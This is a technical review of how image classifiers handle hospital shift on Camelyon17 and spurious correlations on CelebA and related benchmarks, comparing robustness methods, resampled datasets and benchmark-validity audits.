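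Pretraining can also leak information about the test data, because the pretraining data may contain images from the test domain or something close to it. To reduce this risk, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses no human labels. The first WILDS track allows only random weights.

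The choice of seed also affects results most on the strict track. WILDS's *get started* page advises against using Camelyon17 as the only dataset for developing methods, because test results vary so much between seeds. Using stain jitter or CLIP largely removes this variation.

### Do pathology models still recognize the hospital?

Since 2023, developers have released many pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. Users typically keep such a network fixed and train a small classifier on its features. So far, pretraining on tissue from many sources has not made hospital differences irrelevant.

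*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encode the medical centre. Their features predicted the centre more accurately than they predicted the tissue source or the type of cancer. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), accuracy in predicting the centre was between 93% and 99% for all but one model.

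The 2025 study introduced a robustness index to measure the balance between biology and hospital, based on which images have similar features. For a tumour patch, biology dominates if the most similar images are mostly tumour patches from other hospitals, and the hospital dominates if they are mostly normal patches from the same hospital. A score above 1 means that biology dominates overall. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, and only slightly.

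Later evaluations reached similar conclusions. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes an analysis by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 models had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Combining stain normalization with a correction of the features did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres. In 2026, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* proposed another measure and ranked 20 models on three benchmarks. The rankings were similar on all three, so a model's robustness seems fairly stable across datasets.

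A model can encode which hospital an image came from without making more mistakes, if the classifier trained on its features ignores that information. The 2025 study found that the information does cause harm when classifying cancer types, as misclassified images tended to resemble images of another class from the same centre. The evidence for tumour detection on Camelyon17 is less direct. PathoROB, a robustness benchmark for pathology models, includes CAMELYON slides, but its index measures similarity between features and can't be converted into accuracy at the WILDS test hospital. A classifier trained on the official split also gains little from using the hospital, because hospital and label are independent in the training data. Experiments that deliberately correlate the two test this weakness more severely.

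The source of the pretraining slides also matters. CAMELYON17 contains 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals, and WILDS uses only the 50 with tumour outlines. Pretraining on the full collection would expose a model to the test hospital's colours, and possibly to the test slides themselves. A pretrained model's score counts as a result for an unseen hospital only if its developers kept all 1,000 slides out of pretraining, which has to be checked for each model.

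*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models, including Virchow2, to reduce the influence of the hospital. It measures their robustness with PathoROB.

### Knowledge of histology or a general method?

Researchers looking for a general debiasing method have good reason to discount the 25-point gain from stain jitter, because pathologists and engineers already knew that colour was unreliable and built that knowledge into the training images. Random colour changes can be useless or harmful on other tasks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on identifying birds from sound, randomly changing the colours of the spectrograms did not improve accuracy on recordings from new microphones. On CelebA, large random colour changes could erase the difference between blond and brown hair, which the model has to recognize.

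Gao and colleagues reply that some outside knowledge is unavoidable when there are only a few training domains. Data from three hospitals can't show which of many differences will matter at a fourth. Methods that look general can depend on such knowledge too. Group DRO, for example, works on CelebA only after someone has identified gender as the problem and supplied the labels.

They also show that the principle works on other tasks, though with different augmentations. Augmentations designed for wildlife photographs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 33.3% with the best alternative to 36.5%. Those designed for bird recordings raised it from 31.8% to 37.8%. On both datasets, also randomizing the useful habitat features made the results worse. They did not run that comparison on Camelyon17, so it is unclear whether preserving stage-related features helped there.

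Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached 96.0% without any special treatment of stains, which complicates both positions. A high score therefore does not require histological knowledge, although the alternative requires a much larger network and a huge collection of images.

A hospital that wants to detect tumours can use stain augmentation whether or not the gain counts as general, since the method adds little work to training. The hospital would still need to test the model on its own slides. Even with colour jitter, the DenseNet-121 was 6 points less accurate at the test hospital than at the training hospitals, and colour changes can't prepare a model for differences in tissue preparation or patients.

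## Versions of Camelyon17 in which the hospital predicts the label

In the standard version of Camelyon17, half of each hospital's patches show tumour, so recognizing the hospital doesn't help a model find tumours. Real medical data is often less balanced. Delzer and Bender give the example of one hospital that mostly screens healthy people and another that specializes in treating breast cancer. A model trained on slides from both could score well just by telling the hospitals' stains apart. Several research teams have resampled Camelyon17 to create this kind of shortcut, which makes the dataset more like CelebA as a test.

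### A worked example with two hospitals

To resample, a researcher picks two hospitals and discards patches, without altering any images, until the rest have the intended proportions. Suppose 10,000 patches remain, half of them tumour, with 90% of the tumour patches from hospital A and 90% of the normal patches from hospital B. The table shows the four groups and how a model would perform if it used only the hospital, predicting "tumour" for hospital A and "normal" for hospital B.

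| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumour** | 4,500 patches, 100% correct | 500 patches, 0% correct |
| **Normal** | 500 patches, 0% correct | 4,500 patches, 100% correct |

The model's average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. On a test set with four equal groups, its average would fall to 50%. The mutual information between hospital and label is

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

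That is about six times the figure for gender and hair colour in CelebA.

Papers measure the strength of the correlation on different scales. One is Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are independent. With two hospitals, it is 1 when hospital and label each determine the other. The table converts between the scales for two equally large hospitals and two equally large classes.

| Share of each class from its usual hospital | Cramér's V | Mutual information | Patches in each minority group, out of 10,000 |
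|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 0.50 | 0.19 bits | 1,250 |
| **90%** | 0.80 | 0.53 bits | 500 |
| **98%** | 0.96 | 0.86 bits | 100 |
| **100%** | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 0 |

CelebA's training set has a Cramér's V of about 0.31. At 100%, where the hospital fully determines the label, two of the four groups are empty, so Group DRO has no counterexamples to give more weight to. The number of counterexamples also depends on the size of the dataset, which neither Cramér's V nor the percentage reflects.

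### Eight patches in each minority group

Delzer and Bender used patches from two hospitals. Patches from one have a pink colour cast, and those from the other are more purple. In the symmetric version, 98% of the normal patches come from one hospital and 98% of the tumour patches from the other. In the asymmetric version, the normal patches come equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the tumour patches come from one. The mutual information between hospital and label is 0.86 bits in the symmetric version and 0.26 bits in the asymmetric version.

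Both versions have only 800 training patches and 200 validation patches, which leaves eight training patches in each minority group. Delzer and Bender chose this size because medical data is often scarce and earlier studies had tested methods with hundreds of minority examples. The test set has 1,700 patches from each of the four groups.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with ERM on the symmetric version scored 99.0% on the validation set. On the test set, its mean group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%, so its predictions depended almost entirely on the hospital. The validation results barely showed this. The network made two validation errors, both in the same minority group, and classified both patches in the other minority group correctly. If its test accuracy was close to 100% on the two majority groups, it was only about 12% on that other minority group.

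Delzer and Bender then tried to correct the trained network with five methods:

- DFR refits the last layer, here on 32 balanced patches from the training set.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that separates the hospitals and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to that direction.
- CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer. If an edit has left the tissue's true class unchanged, the edited image becomes a new training example with its original label.

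| | Symmetric: mean of groups | Symmetric: worst group | Asymmetric: mean of groups | Asymmetric: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 55.3% | 9.2% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| **DFR** | 63.2% | 23.0% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| **Group DRO** | 72.6% | 53.9% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| **P-ClArC** | 72.1% | 62.6% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| **RR-ClArC** | 81.3% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 54.9% |
| **CFKD** | 78.7% | 45.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% |

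Group DRO did no better than ERM on the standard version, where the test hospital is new. It raised worst-group accuracy by 45 points in the symmetric version and 34 in the asymmetric one, because the training data for both contains a few examples of every test group. DFR had less to learn from its 32 patches, since the network already classified them all correctly.

The order of the methods is much less certain. RR-ClArC has the highest mean in the symmetric version and the lowest in the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per version, so the table can't show how much of this change in rank is due to the seed.

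All the methods except CFKD used the true hospital labels. CFKD needs an expert to judge the edited images, and here a model trained on balanced data served as the expert. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the hospital by clustering heatmaps of what the network responded to. This failed on the symmetric version. On the asymmetric version, it lowered Group DRO's mean group accuracy from 81.0% to 77.0%.

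### Correlated training hospitals and a new test hospital

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, introduced a spurious correlation between hospital and label in the training data and kept the official test hospital. In the extreme version of their dataset, Camelyon17-CS, two training hospitals supply only normal patches and the third supplies only tumour patches. For weaker correlations, they mixed in patches that break this pattern and kept the dataset the same size.

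The study compared supervised training with methods that learn features without labels. Self-supervised methods learn to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, while autoencoders learn to reconstruct the image. After training, the study fitted a new last layer on 10% of the test hospital's patches and measured average accuracy on the other 90%.

| Training data | Supervised | Self-supervised, mean of three methods | Autoencoders, mean of four methods |
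|---|---|---|---|
| **Official training hospitals, no added correlation** | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| **Correlation of 0.5** | 81.5% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| **Correlation of 1** | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% |

Supervised accuracy dropped 8 points between the two correlated versions, which is more than three standard errors over ten seeds. The versions are the same size, so the drop isn't due to having less data. Features learned without labels lost less accuracy on average, though one self-supervised method, BYOL, fell to 74.8%.

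These scores are higher than a test on an unseen hospital would give, because the last layer was fitted on about 8,500 labelled patches from the test hospital. When the last layer was fitted on the training hospitals instead, supervised accuracy was 67.5% at a correlation of 1. Shi and colleagues also trained every model with random colour changes and greyscale images, which probably weakened the shortcut.

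Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used Camelyon17 as one of six datasets in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, with the hospital as the spurious attribute. Their general method combines all the examples that follow the correlation with a varying number from an uncorrelated set. Every combination of attribute and label is equally common in the test data, so average accuracy equals the mean of the group accuracies. They already sample rare combinations more often when training their baseline network, so a gain over it is not the same as a gain over ERM.

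CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different value of the attribute, did best most consistently under spurious correlation across the six datasets. On Camelyon17, it redraws a patch in another hospital's style, which can add examples to the rare groups. Wiles and colleagues also found that ordinary colour jitter harmed performance on Camelyon17, whereas Gao and colleagues found that stain jitter greatly improved it. This may be partly because ordinary jitter doesn't vary the two dyes separately.

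### Raising the correlation in steps

Pathology foundation models encode the hospital in their features, but a classifier trained on balanced data gains little from using it. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the label. The classifiers labeled whole slides using features from six fixed pathology models. The slides came from CAMELYON16, the predecessor of CAMELYON17, which has 399 slides from two hospitals, and from three other cancer datasets.

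They trained classifiers at Cramér's V values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, always with the same number of slides, and tested them on slides with no correlation. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose. To summarize each model, they used the area under the curve of balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. With B(V) as the balanced accuracy at level V, the area is

AUCC = [ ½ B(0) + B(0.25) + B(0.5) + B(0.75) + ½ B(1) ] / 4

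Scores on CAMELYON16 ranged from 54.7% to 79.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best model, CONCH, scored 79.1% with one way of combining a slide's patches and 66.2% with another, so the hospital information in the features only partly explains the scores.

AUCC also mixes overall accuracy with robustness. A classifier whose accuracy stays at 65% throughout and one whose accuracy falls from 84% to 78%, 68%, 52% and 40% both score 65%. KEEP, another of the six models, had features that were among the least affected by the hospital on two measures. But with the combination method that gave CONCH 79.1%, KEEP had the lowest AUCC on CAMELYON16, at 54.8%, possibly because it was worse at finding tumour.

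Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, which removes each hospital's typical shift and scale from the features. It improved 9 of the 12 combinations on CAMELYON16 but only 5 of the 36 on the other datasets.

### CIV-DG and its undefined groups

In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) added a synthetic binary variable D to Camelyon17 to stand in for patient characteristics that influence which hospital someone attends. They resampled the data so that D = 0 is more common at hospitals 0 and 1, and D = 1 is more common at hospitals 3 and 4. They left the tumour labels unchanged.

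Their method trains a predictor alongside a second network, the critic, which looks for prediction errors that vary by hospital among patches with the same D. The predictor minimizes

classification loss + λ × ‖mean of (error × critic output)‖²

where the critic's output has its average for each value of D subtracted. The penalty is small when a patch's hospital says nothing about the error once D is known.

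This resampling correlates D with the hospital, but it doesn't necessarily correlate the hospital with tumour. If the resampling ignores the label, the hospital and label remain independent, as in the standard version, and the experiment doesn't test the kind of shortcut in the worked example.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| **DFR** | 91.9% | 69.9% |
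| **CIV-DG** | 93.2% | 70.5% |

Bai and colleagues don't define the groups behind their worst-group accuracy or give the resampling ratio. CIV-DG misclassified 6.8% of all patches and 29.5% of the worst group. If both figures come from the same patches, the worst group contains at most about 23% of them. It therefore can't be one of four equal groups, or one of the two classes in the official test set, which is split evenly between them. It could be a rare combination of D and label.

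CIV-DG beats DFR on the worst group by only 0.6 points, about one standard error over five runs, although this has been described as a clear improvement.

### Different meanings of worst-group accuracy

On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy nearly always refers to the same four groups. On Camelyon17, the groups can be hospitals, pairs of hospital and label, or groups based on a synthetic variable. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the hospital detector from the worked example under each definition, assuming that D = 0 for 90% of hospital A's patches and 10% of hospital B's, regardless of the label.

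| Measure | Test data with the training proportions | Test data with four equal hospital-label groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy** | 90% | 50% |
| **Worst hospital** | 90% | 50% |
| **Worst pair of hospital and label** | 0% | 0% |
| **Worst value of D** | 90% | 50% |
| **Worst pair of D and label** | 50% | 10% |

The same model's worst-group accuracy can be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how the groups are defined. Accuracy by hospital hides the shortcut because each hospital's total combines a group the model always gets right with one it always gets wrong. Grouping by D and label reveals only part of the problem, since each group contains patches from both hospitals.

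Worst-hospital accuracy also depends on which hospitals a test includes. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) reports results by hospital on MiniCAMELYON17, a derivative with about 121 slides. The dataset's description lists five hospitals, but the released data has six hospital identifiers, and the paper keeps all six. The worst-performing hospital changed when the paper used image crops at native resolution.

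### What a paper needs to report

To make a resampled version reproducible, and its scores interpretable, a paper needs to state:

- Which hospitals it used, by their WILDS numbers. According to *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), hospitals 0, 3 and 4 are for training, 2 is for validation and 1 is for testing. Shi and colleagues number their training hospitals 1, 2 and 3, so they must be using a different scheme.
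- How many patches each pair of hospital and label has in the training, validation and test sets. A correlation of 0.5 doesn't determine these counts when there are three hospitals of different sizes.
- Which slides the patches come from, and whether any slide contributes to both training and test data.
- How it defines the groups in worst-group accuracy, and how large the smallest one is.
- Which data and group labels it used for model selection, whether it changed colours during training, and how many seeds it ran.

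A published list of the selected patches and their splits would identify the hospitals, slides and patch counts. Code can do the same if it fixes the random seed used for resampling. Delzer and Bender call their hospitals only A and B, but they provide their source code with the study.

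## Whether different benchmarks favour the same methods

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 40 points in the original experiment, but it did no better than ERM on the standard version of Camelyon17. Several studies have run the same methods on many benchmarks to find out whether such differences follow a pattern.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In diversity shift, some features occur in only one of the two datasets, such as the colours of an unfamiliar stain. In correlation shift, the same features occur in both but relate differently to the label.

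Let z stand for the features that don't determine the label, and let p and q be the distributions of the training and test data. The two measures are

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features that occur in both

where the sum runs over the labels y. Each measure lies between 0 and 1. The definitions also imply that the two add up to at most 1, so a dataset with a diversity shift close to 1 has almost no room for correlation shift.

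With gender as the only feature, the official CelebA split has no diversity shift and a correlation shift of only about 0.02, because blond hair is about as rare among men in the test set as in the training set. The standard benchmark is hard because it scores methods on the group where they do worst, not because the link between gender and hair colour changes in the test set.

Ye and colleagues therefore resampled CelebA to create a shift:

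| | Blond men | Blond women | Non-blond men | Non-blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First training set** | 462 | 11,671 | 11,671 | 462 |
| **Second training set** | 924 | 11,209 | 11,209 | 924 |
| **Test set** | 362 | 362 | 362 | 362 |

This task differs from the standard one. The two hair classes are the same size, and non-blond women, the largest group in the official split, are as rare as blond men. Labelling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for 94% of the training images, compared with 55% in the official split. The score is average accuracy on four equal groups, not worst-group accuracy. The paper reports a dataset of 27,040 images, but the group counts add up to 49,980.

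Ye and colleagues estimated the two shifts by training a network to tell training images from test images and comparing how its features were distributed in each. They estimated a diversity shift of 0.02 and a correlation shift of 0.29 for their version of CelebA, compared with 1.07 and 0.00 for Camelyon17.

The estimated diversity shift of 1.07 is above the theoretical maximum, which can happen because the method approximates the integrals from random samples. With an error bar of 0.80, the estimate gives little idea of the true size. The correlation shift of zero is more plausible, since hospital and label are independent in the standard version of Camelyon17.

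### Which methods did well on each shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift, including Camelyon17, and three dominated by correlation shift, including their version of CelebA. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point if it was below. The ranking scores in the table are the totals for each kind of shift.

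| Method | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Camelyon17 accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RSC** | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 85.9% |
| **MMD** | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 86.0% |
| **SagNet** | +1 | −2 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| **ERM** | 0 | 0 | 94.7% | 87.2% |
| **Group DRO** | −1 | +1 | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| **VREx** | −1 | +1 | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| **ERDG** | −2 | 0 | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| **DANN** | −2 | −3 | 94.9% | 86.0% |

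RSC hides the features a network relies on most, so that the network has to learn others. MMD penalizes differences in features between training domains, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between them. SagNet discourages reliance on image style, and ERDG uses entropy to make features less specific to one domain.

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet did better than ERM under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift, while Group DRO and VREx did the opposite. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test methods on both kinds of dataset. They say the findings of a concurrent study by Wiles and colleagues are mostly consistent with their own.

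The evidence that some methods handle correlation shift is weak. Group DRO and VREx gained points only on coloured handwritten digits. Group DRO scored 32.5% there and ERM scored 29.9%, but random guessing would score 50% on this two-class task. On CelebA, no method scored above ERM's error bar.

Group DRO's small gain on CelebA in *OoD-Bench* is consistent with its success on the standard task. The benchmark's code builds on DomainBed, a library for domain generalization, so Group DRO's groups were presumably the two training sets rather than the four combinations of hair colour and gender. In the first training set 3.8% of the men are blond, and in the second 7.6% are, so reweighting the two sets can't raise that share above 7.6%.

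The Camelyon17 scores are also unusual. ERM reached 94.7%, compared with 70.3% in the original WILDS experiment. Ye and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain much of the difference. Most of the methods scored within about a percentage point of each other, and because ERM's error bar was only 0.1 percentage points, tiny differences in accuracy could raise or lower a method's ranking score by a point.

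Across all 16 methods, the correlation between accuracy on Camelyon17 and accuracy on CelebA is 0.06. Without MLDG, which did badly on both, it is −0.41. ERDG had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17 and the lowest on CelebA. With so few methods and such small differences in accuracy, a correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that methods that do well on one dataset tend to do well on the other.

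### Four types of subpopulation shift

SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets. It includes CelebA but not Camelyon17. The researchers split a model's prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

Here "core" stands for the features that define the label, and *a* for the attribute. The middle factor measures the effect of the attribute, and the last how common the class is. In CelebA's training data, 15% of the images show blond people. If the core features are ignored, being a man multiplies the probability of being blond by 0.14, and being a woman by 1.6.

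Changes in the last two factors produce four basic types of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** some values of the attribute are missing from training.

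Yang and colleagues classify CelebA as a case of spurious correlation and class imbalance. It has little attribute imbalance, since 42% of the training images show men. Waterbirds has spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance. Its attribute and label are also much more strongly correlated, with a normalized mutual information of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for CelebA. The standard version of Camelyon17 would come closest to attribute generalization, with the hospital as the attribute.

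Existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and often made results worse under attribute generalization. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the network layers that produce features and for the classifier that uses them. The table shows the gains in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

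| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced data for the classifier** | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| **Balanced data for the features** | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The classifier results fit DFR's success on CelebA, where retraining the last layer was enough. Neither kind of balancing helped with attribute values missing from training, and Camelyon17 poses the same problem because its test images come from an unseen hospital.

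The choice of measure can change the ranking even on one dataset. With group labels available, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% for ERM. But only 61.5% of the people whom Group DRO labelled blond were blond, compared with 76.4% for ERM. MMD had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the 19 methods listed, at 24.4%, but the highest precision for blond people, at 90.1%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision on other datasets too.

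### How much CelebA and Waterbirds agree

Bell and colleagues used the SubpopBench scores to measure how closely benchmarks agree. Worst-group accuracies on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

One method, MMD, accounts for much of the disagreement between CelebA and Waterbirds. Across the 19 methods that Yang and colleagues list with group labels available, the correlation between scores on the two datasets is 0.38. MMD scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but 24.4% on CelebA, and without it the correlation rises to 0.70. This shows how strongly one unusual result can affect these correlations, although removing a method after seeing its scores is not a fair test of agreement.

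Sampling error may explain part of the disagreement with NICO++. Its test set has about 50 images per group, so an accuracy of 38% on one group has a standard error of about 7 points. That is larger than the standard deviation between methods on that benchmark, which is 5.8 points.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Disagreement alone doesn't reveal which benchmark to trust. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

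1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

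Convergent validity requires a definition of "similar" benchmarks. The mutual information between the attribute and the label is not enough, because it does not measure how easily a model can learn either one. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were replaced with noise, the background annotations would still be correlated with the label, but a model could no longer use the background to predict the label.

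Bell and colleagues instead define a statistic K that depends on the model:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | images, reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | images, ERM model) ]

The reweighted model is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which penalizes reliance on the spurious attribute. K is high when this model predicts the worst group's labels much better than ERM does. For example, if ERM gives a blond man an 8% probability of being blond and the reweighted model gives him 87%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.39.

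As intended, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation in CelebA and Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted model with Group DRO gave almost the same values of K (correlation 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference to how the benchmarks compared.

Convergent validity was tested by plotting the agreement between pairs of benchmarks against the difference in their K. Agreement should fall as the difference grows. The convergent-validity score is the steepness of that fall, so higher is better.

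| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| **CheXpert (chest X-rays)** | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| **Waterbirds** | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| **Citybirds** | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| **MetaShift (cats and dogs)** | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| **Animals vs. Plants** | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
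| **ImageNetBG** | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| **MultiNLI (sentence pairs)** | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

CelebA met all three requirements and had the highest K of the 11 benchmarks in the audit. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, met none. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with the continent as a spurious attribute that models can hardly detect.

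Under the third requirement, only benchmarks with similar K must agree strongly. CelebA can therefore meet it while agreeing only mildly with Waterbirds, since their K values differ by 1.07.

The high K also shows why the strength of a correlation is a poor guide to the harm it does. CelebA's K is almost twice that of Waterbirds, even though its attribute is much less informative about the label. Class imbalance probably contributes to this difference, because weighting by group size corrects for the rarity of blond people as well as for the correlation with gender, and K can't separate the two. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the threshold for labelling a man blond was 48. Class imbalance alone would have made it 5.7, which is 45% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

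### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the chosen method with that of Group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

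| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Chosen method | Its accuracy | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| **CheXpert** | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| **Citybirds** | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| **Coloured digits** | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| **MetaShift** | Coloured digits | LISA | 72.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
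| **NICO++** | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| **Waterbirds** | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| **Dollar Street** | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.8% |

CBLoss gives more weight to rare classes or groups, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world.

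Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. Most of the gains were small. On CelebA, the chosen method beat Group DRO by 0.2 points, less than the effect of classifying one more photograph of a blond man correctly. On MetaShift, it was 7.7 points worse than resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, choosing by K was about 0.3 points better than always using Group DRO and 0.5 points worse than always using resampling.

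These results don't establish that matching K is better than picking one dependable method. Bell and colleagues also found that Group DRO, resampling, reweighting and CRT (which retrains the classifier on balanced data) scored high with little variation between benchmarks.

### Limits of the audit

The test of convergent validity uses few benchmarks, and none is close to CelebA in difficulty, as measured by K. The nearest is CheXpert, whose K is 1.04 lower. The audit therefore can't show whether CelebA would favour the same methods as a benchmark of similar difficulty. Waterbirds is close in difficulty to both CheXpert and Citybirds. But Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by putting the birds from Waterbirds on urban and rural backgrounds, so agreement between the two bird benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures robustness in general.

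The pass marks are also partly a matter of judgement. Animals vs. Plants passed the test for discriminative power with a standard deviation of 2.96 points between methods, while ImageNetBG failed with 2.16. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can distort the standard deviation, and that a benchmark can pass one of their tests without meeting the requirement the test is meant to check.

All three tests need well-defined groups, and K needs group labels to train the reweighted model. Randomly changing some of the labels made K less able to detect a spurious correlation. A benchmark could therefore get a low K because its annotations are poor or because they describe the wrong attribute. K can't be compared between different kinds of model, so the audit had no suitable neighbour for its text benchmark of online comments.

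Validity in this sense is separate from whether researchers should use a dataset, and Bell and colleagues still recommend against CelebA on ethical grounds.

### Camelyon17 in the WILDS reanalysis

Bell and colleagues include Camelyon17 only in an appendix to their audit, where they correlate the scores that Koh and colleagues published for the WILDS datasets. They report disagreement between these benchmarks too.

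This comparison can show whether the published rankings match, but Koh and colleagues compared only four methods: ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. A correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. CelebA is not a WILDS dataset, so the reanalysis also can't show whether CelebA and Camelyon17 favour the same methods.

The reanalysis also does not test Camelyon17 against the three requirements. Calculating K in the usual way would not help much, because reweighting has no correlation between hospital and label to remove. K would probably be close to zero even though ERM fails badly at the test hospital. A low K would mean that the benchmark's difficulty comes from something other than a correlation between hospital and label.

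### Benchmark choices in 2025 and 2026

In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared methods on several datasets but did not repeat the audit. The size of the improvement varied widely between methods, and no method was systematically better on either the symmetric or the asymmetric versions of the datasets. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions had the highest average scores, with CFKD first, but CFKD did no better than ERM on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17.

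Recent papers still use the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adopts it from OoDBench+ and calls it a particularly useful way to classify shifts between domains.

Some new method papers show less sign of following the audit's advice on choosing benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on six datasets, including CelebA and MultiNLI. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five, including CelebA, Waterbirds and coloured digits. Neither includes Camelyon17 or another standard test on an unseen domain, so even high scores on all their datasets would not show how the methods perform under diversity shift.
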